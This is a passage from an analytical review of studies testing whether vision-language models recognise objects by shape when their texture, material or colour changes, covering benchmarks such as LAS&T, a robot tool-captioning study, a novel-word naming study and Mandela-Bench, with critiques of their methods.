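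### Newer models and real photographs

*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski, 2025) extended the test to more models and to flat shapes, with a collection called LAS&T. The paper's results on 3D renderings for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are identical to those in the 2024 paper, so they aren't independent confirmation. The newest models in its 2026 version, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025.

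In the table, the orientation test gives all the objects the same material. The final column uses real photographs in which all three properties changed.

| | Orientation | Material | Orientation and material | All three | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 98% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 93% | 98% | 91% | 88% | 90% |
| Grok 2 | 92% | 95% | 89% | 82% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 98% | 87% | 80% | 83% |
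| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 85% | 82% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81% | 90% | 80% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 84% | 93% | 79% | 75% | 70% |

When the pose stayed the same, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched objects across materials as well as people did. When the object was rotated, also changing its material lowered o4-mini's accuracy by only 2 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 5. Each test had a few hundred questions, so differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. The best model therefore seems to have more trouble recognising shapes from new angles than coping with new surfaces.

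For the photographs, Eppel and colleagues used household objects, rocks, cast shapes and abstract clay shapes. They painted the objects, wrapped them in paper, or coated them with glue and then sand, spice, coal or grass. They also cast some shapes in different materials. The 130 photographs show the objects indoors and outdoors, by day and night.

Most models scored about as well on these photographs as on the rendered pictures. This is good evidence that the models' errors weren't mainly due to the rendered pictures looking artificial. But the photographs don't isolate the effect of material, because the object's orientation and setting changed at the same time. They may also have been easier. Plain cosine similarity between CLIP's encodings picked the right match for 78% of the photographs but only 55% of the hardest rendered pictures, which suggests that the photographs of each object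 had more in common than the rendered pictures did.

Training a small network to extract shape information from CLIP's encodings raised accuracy on the hardest rendered pictures from 55% to 80%, so the encodings contained more shape information than the similarity scores showed. A separate network trained on images for this task reached 97%, the same as people. Eppel and colleagues conclude that CLIP's encodings lack some of the shape information in the pictures, which seems likely, though a better extraction method might narrow the gap.

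GPT-4o came closer to human accuracy when matching materials than when matching shapes. When the objects and settings differed, it chose the panel with the same material 91% of the time, compared with 93% for people, so its errors on shape can't come from a general inability to see what the panels contain. Other models were less accurate at matching materials, with o4-mini at 82% and Qwen2-VL 72B at 59%.

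### Familiar and abstract shapes

A model might match two elephants in different materials by recognising each as an elephant, without comparing their shapes in detail. Eppel and colleagues test this with the flat shapes in LAS&T, some abstract and some familiar. They made the abstract shapes by taking one colour channel of a photograph, setting a random brightness threshold, and keeping a connected region, which might be part of a cloud, a shadow or a patch of rust. The familiar shapes were hand-drawn outlines of things such as people, cars, chairs and cats from COCO, a collection of labelled photographs.

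They rotated each shape and gave both the shape and the background new colours or new textures. People matched every version almost perfectly.

| | Abstract, plain colours | Familiar, plain colours | Abstract, textured | Familiar, textured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 99% | 83% | 92% |
| Grok 2 | 93% | 97% | 77% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 94% | 63% | 79% |
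| Llama 4 Scout | 90% | 96% | 63% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 95% | 58% | 77% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 87% | 95% | 61% | 63% |

Textures reduced accuracy more than plain colours did, usually most for abstract shapes. Part of the difficulty was finding the shape at all. On unrotated abstract shapes, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 100% when the shape was white on black, 85% when it was black on a textured background, and 78% when both shape and background were textured. More than half of that loss came from the background.

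Eppel and colleagues argue that the models rely on categories and verbal descriptions more than on exact shape. The difference in results between familiar and abstract shapes supports this, but the abstract shapes were also more complex, and a busy texture may hide a jagged outline more than a simple one. A better comparison would use familiar and abstract shapes with equally detailed outlines.

The researchers also had a model describe each shape separately, then gave only the descriptions to another model, which chose the match. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, this worked slightly less well than using the picture directly for rotated abstract shapes in plain colours (84% against 90%), but better for textured shapes (68% against 58%). They take the similar scores as a sign that the model's internal representation contains little more than the description.

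I don't think that follows. Two methods can have similar accuracy while failing on different pictures, so comparing the errors picture by picture would be a stronger test. Describing one panel at a time may also have helped the model focus on the shape, which would explain why the text method did better with textures. The scores do show that a fairly general verbal description is often enough to choose between three shapes, so a correct match doesn't prove that a model perceived the exact contour.

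### Real tools and plastic tools

In *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, Tavella, Mearns and Cangelosi (2025) put a camera on a robot arm and compared six models' captions for ten real tools with their captions for ten 3D-printed plastic objects. The models included BLIP-2, Qwen2.5-VL 32B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The captions were scored on six measures of similarity to a person's description, and the average score was higher for the real tools on all six.

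However, the two sets contain mostly different objects and share only the adjustable wrench, hammer and screwdriver. The real set also includes pliers and a multimeter, while the printed set has a pan and several bolts. A wing bolt may be harder to name than a pair of pliers even if both are metal. The printed objects also have simplified shapes and unusual plain colours, so the difference in scores can't measure the effect of plastic alone.

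The three shared objects provide only weak evidence. BLIP-2 recognised the real hammer and screwdriver, but called the printed hammer "a green plastic tool with a handle on it" and the printed screwdriver a green hat. However, the models usually recognised the printed adjustable wrench.

The scoring is also a problem. The human description of the printed hammer was "plastic green hammer", so a caption can match two of the three words by getting the colour and material right, without naming the tool. Tavella and colleagues dropped another measure, based on CLIP, because it was about 0.3 for both sets and nearly the same for people's captions as for the models'. A cleaner study would print exact copies of the ten real tools and score the tool's name separately from its colour and material.

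### When a new surface should change the name

Most of these tests count a model as correct if it gives an object the same name after the surface changes. This is reasonable when the question is what an object represents, such as which animal a figurine depicts, but it can be wrong when the question is what the object is. A sponge carved from marble has the right shape but can't soak up water, so a robot asked to fetch a sponge shouldn't bring it.

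The problem is harder with an invented word such as "dax", because one example doesn't show whether the word depends on shape or material. The best available standard is what people would accept after seeing the same example.

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used this standard in *Would you still call this Dax?*. They generated pictures of 90 things: a third familiar, a third combinations such as a lion with bird feathers, and a third entirely new. They gave each thing an invented name, then altered the pictures in 11 ways, with up to 20 levels of increasing change. For the texture change, an image generator gave the object a new surface, such as slime, while keeping its shape, and software gradually blended the original picture into the new one.

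Models and people saw an original object and an altered version, then rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the same invented name. Thirty people gave 2,400 ratings in total, covering 800 pairs. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2-VL 7B, Idefics3 8B and Molmo2. Most of these models are older than the paper, which is from 2026.

The models were generally too willing to extend a name, mainly when an object's shape had changed. By the tenth level of part removal or shape deformation, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. People and models agreed closely when texture or colour changed. The paper is therefore evidence that models overextend names, but not that they do so because they ignore texture and colour.

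People were also more cautious about new objects. By the final level, they rated altered versions of new objects about two points lower than those of familiar ones, while the models' ratings hardly differed between the two groups. This caution makes sense because people know from experience how much chairs can vary, but a single picture of an unfamiliar object gives them almost no information about how much it can vary.

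Tür and colleagues checked whether Qwen2-VL tended to agree by showing it 1,000 pairs of completely different objects and asking whether both could have the same name. Its most common rating was 3, but it gave 6 in 30% of cases. This tendency would raise a model's score on a test that includes only objects that should keep their names.

The experimenter can correct for it by including pairs that should not share a name. For a yes-or-no question, the formula for d′ is

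d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of matching pairs that the model accepts and F is the share of mismatched pairs that it accepts. Suppose one model accepts 95% of matching pairs and 30% of mismatched ones. Its d′ is 1.64 + 0.52, or about 2.2. Another accepts only 85% of the matching pairs but 2% of the mismatched ones, so its d′ is 1.04 + 2.05, or about 3.1. The second model is better at telling the pairs apart, although a test of matching pairs alone would rank it lower.

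The researchers checked 100 of the more complex alterations by hand and found that 18% were noisy or undesirable. Pictures halfway through the texture series blend two surfaces and may not look like any real material, so results from the final level are easier to interpret than those from the middle.

In a separate task, models had to produce the invented names instead of rating them. They used the new names least for familiar objects, such as a chair called a "blomwich", and GPT-4o mini was especially likely to use the ordinary name. A model may therefore keep answering "chair" because it favours the familiar word, even if it has detected every change in the picture.

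### Remembered appearance and the models of 2026

A familiar picture can create expectations about how surfaces look. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited well-known images so that each contradicted a recorded fact, then asked models whether the pictures were authentic and why. Most of the edits changed people, objects, places or text. One group changed attributes of an event, for example by turning Zinedine Zidane's shirt in the 2006 World Cup final from white to blue.

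Gemini-3.8-Flash identified the altered element in 66.2% of the event-attribute edits, compared with 31.0% for Kimi-K3 and 20.7% for GPT-5.6. Based on all the tests, Bao and colleagues argue that models often judge a familiar picture from memory instead of from what it now shows.

Memory overriding the picture is only one possible explanation for the shirt example. A model might see the blue shirt clearly but not know what France wore that day. Blue is also France's usual colour, so the edit makes the player look more typical while making the photograph less accurate. Asking what colour the shirt is would be a better test of surface perception. If the model answers "white" for the full edited photograph but "blue" for a crop that hides the famous scene, memory is probably overriding the picture.

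Even that would concern the memory of one photograph, which is narrower than knowing what elephants usually look like. Mandela-Bench therefore can't substitute for material tests of newer models. A search in October 2026 found no surface-substitution test of models released that year. The earlier scores are a poor guide to how those models would do, because on the hardest rendered test o4-mini scored 6 points above GPT-4o, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1 point below Gemini 1.5 Pro.

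Researchers could repeat the LAS&T tests on current models fairly easily, because its pictures and code are public. Rendering new pictures would be safer than reusing the published ones, which newer models may have seen in training.
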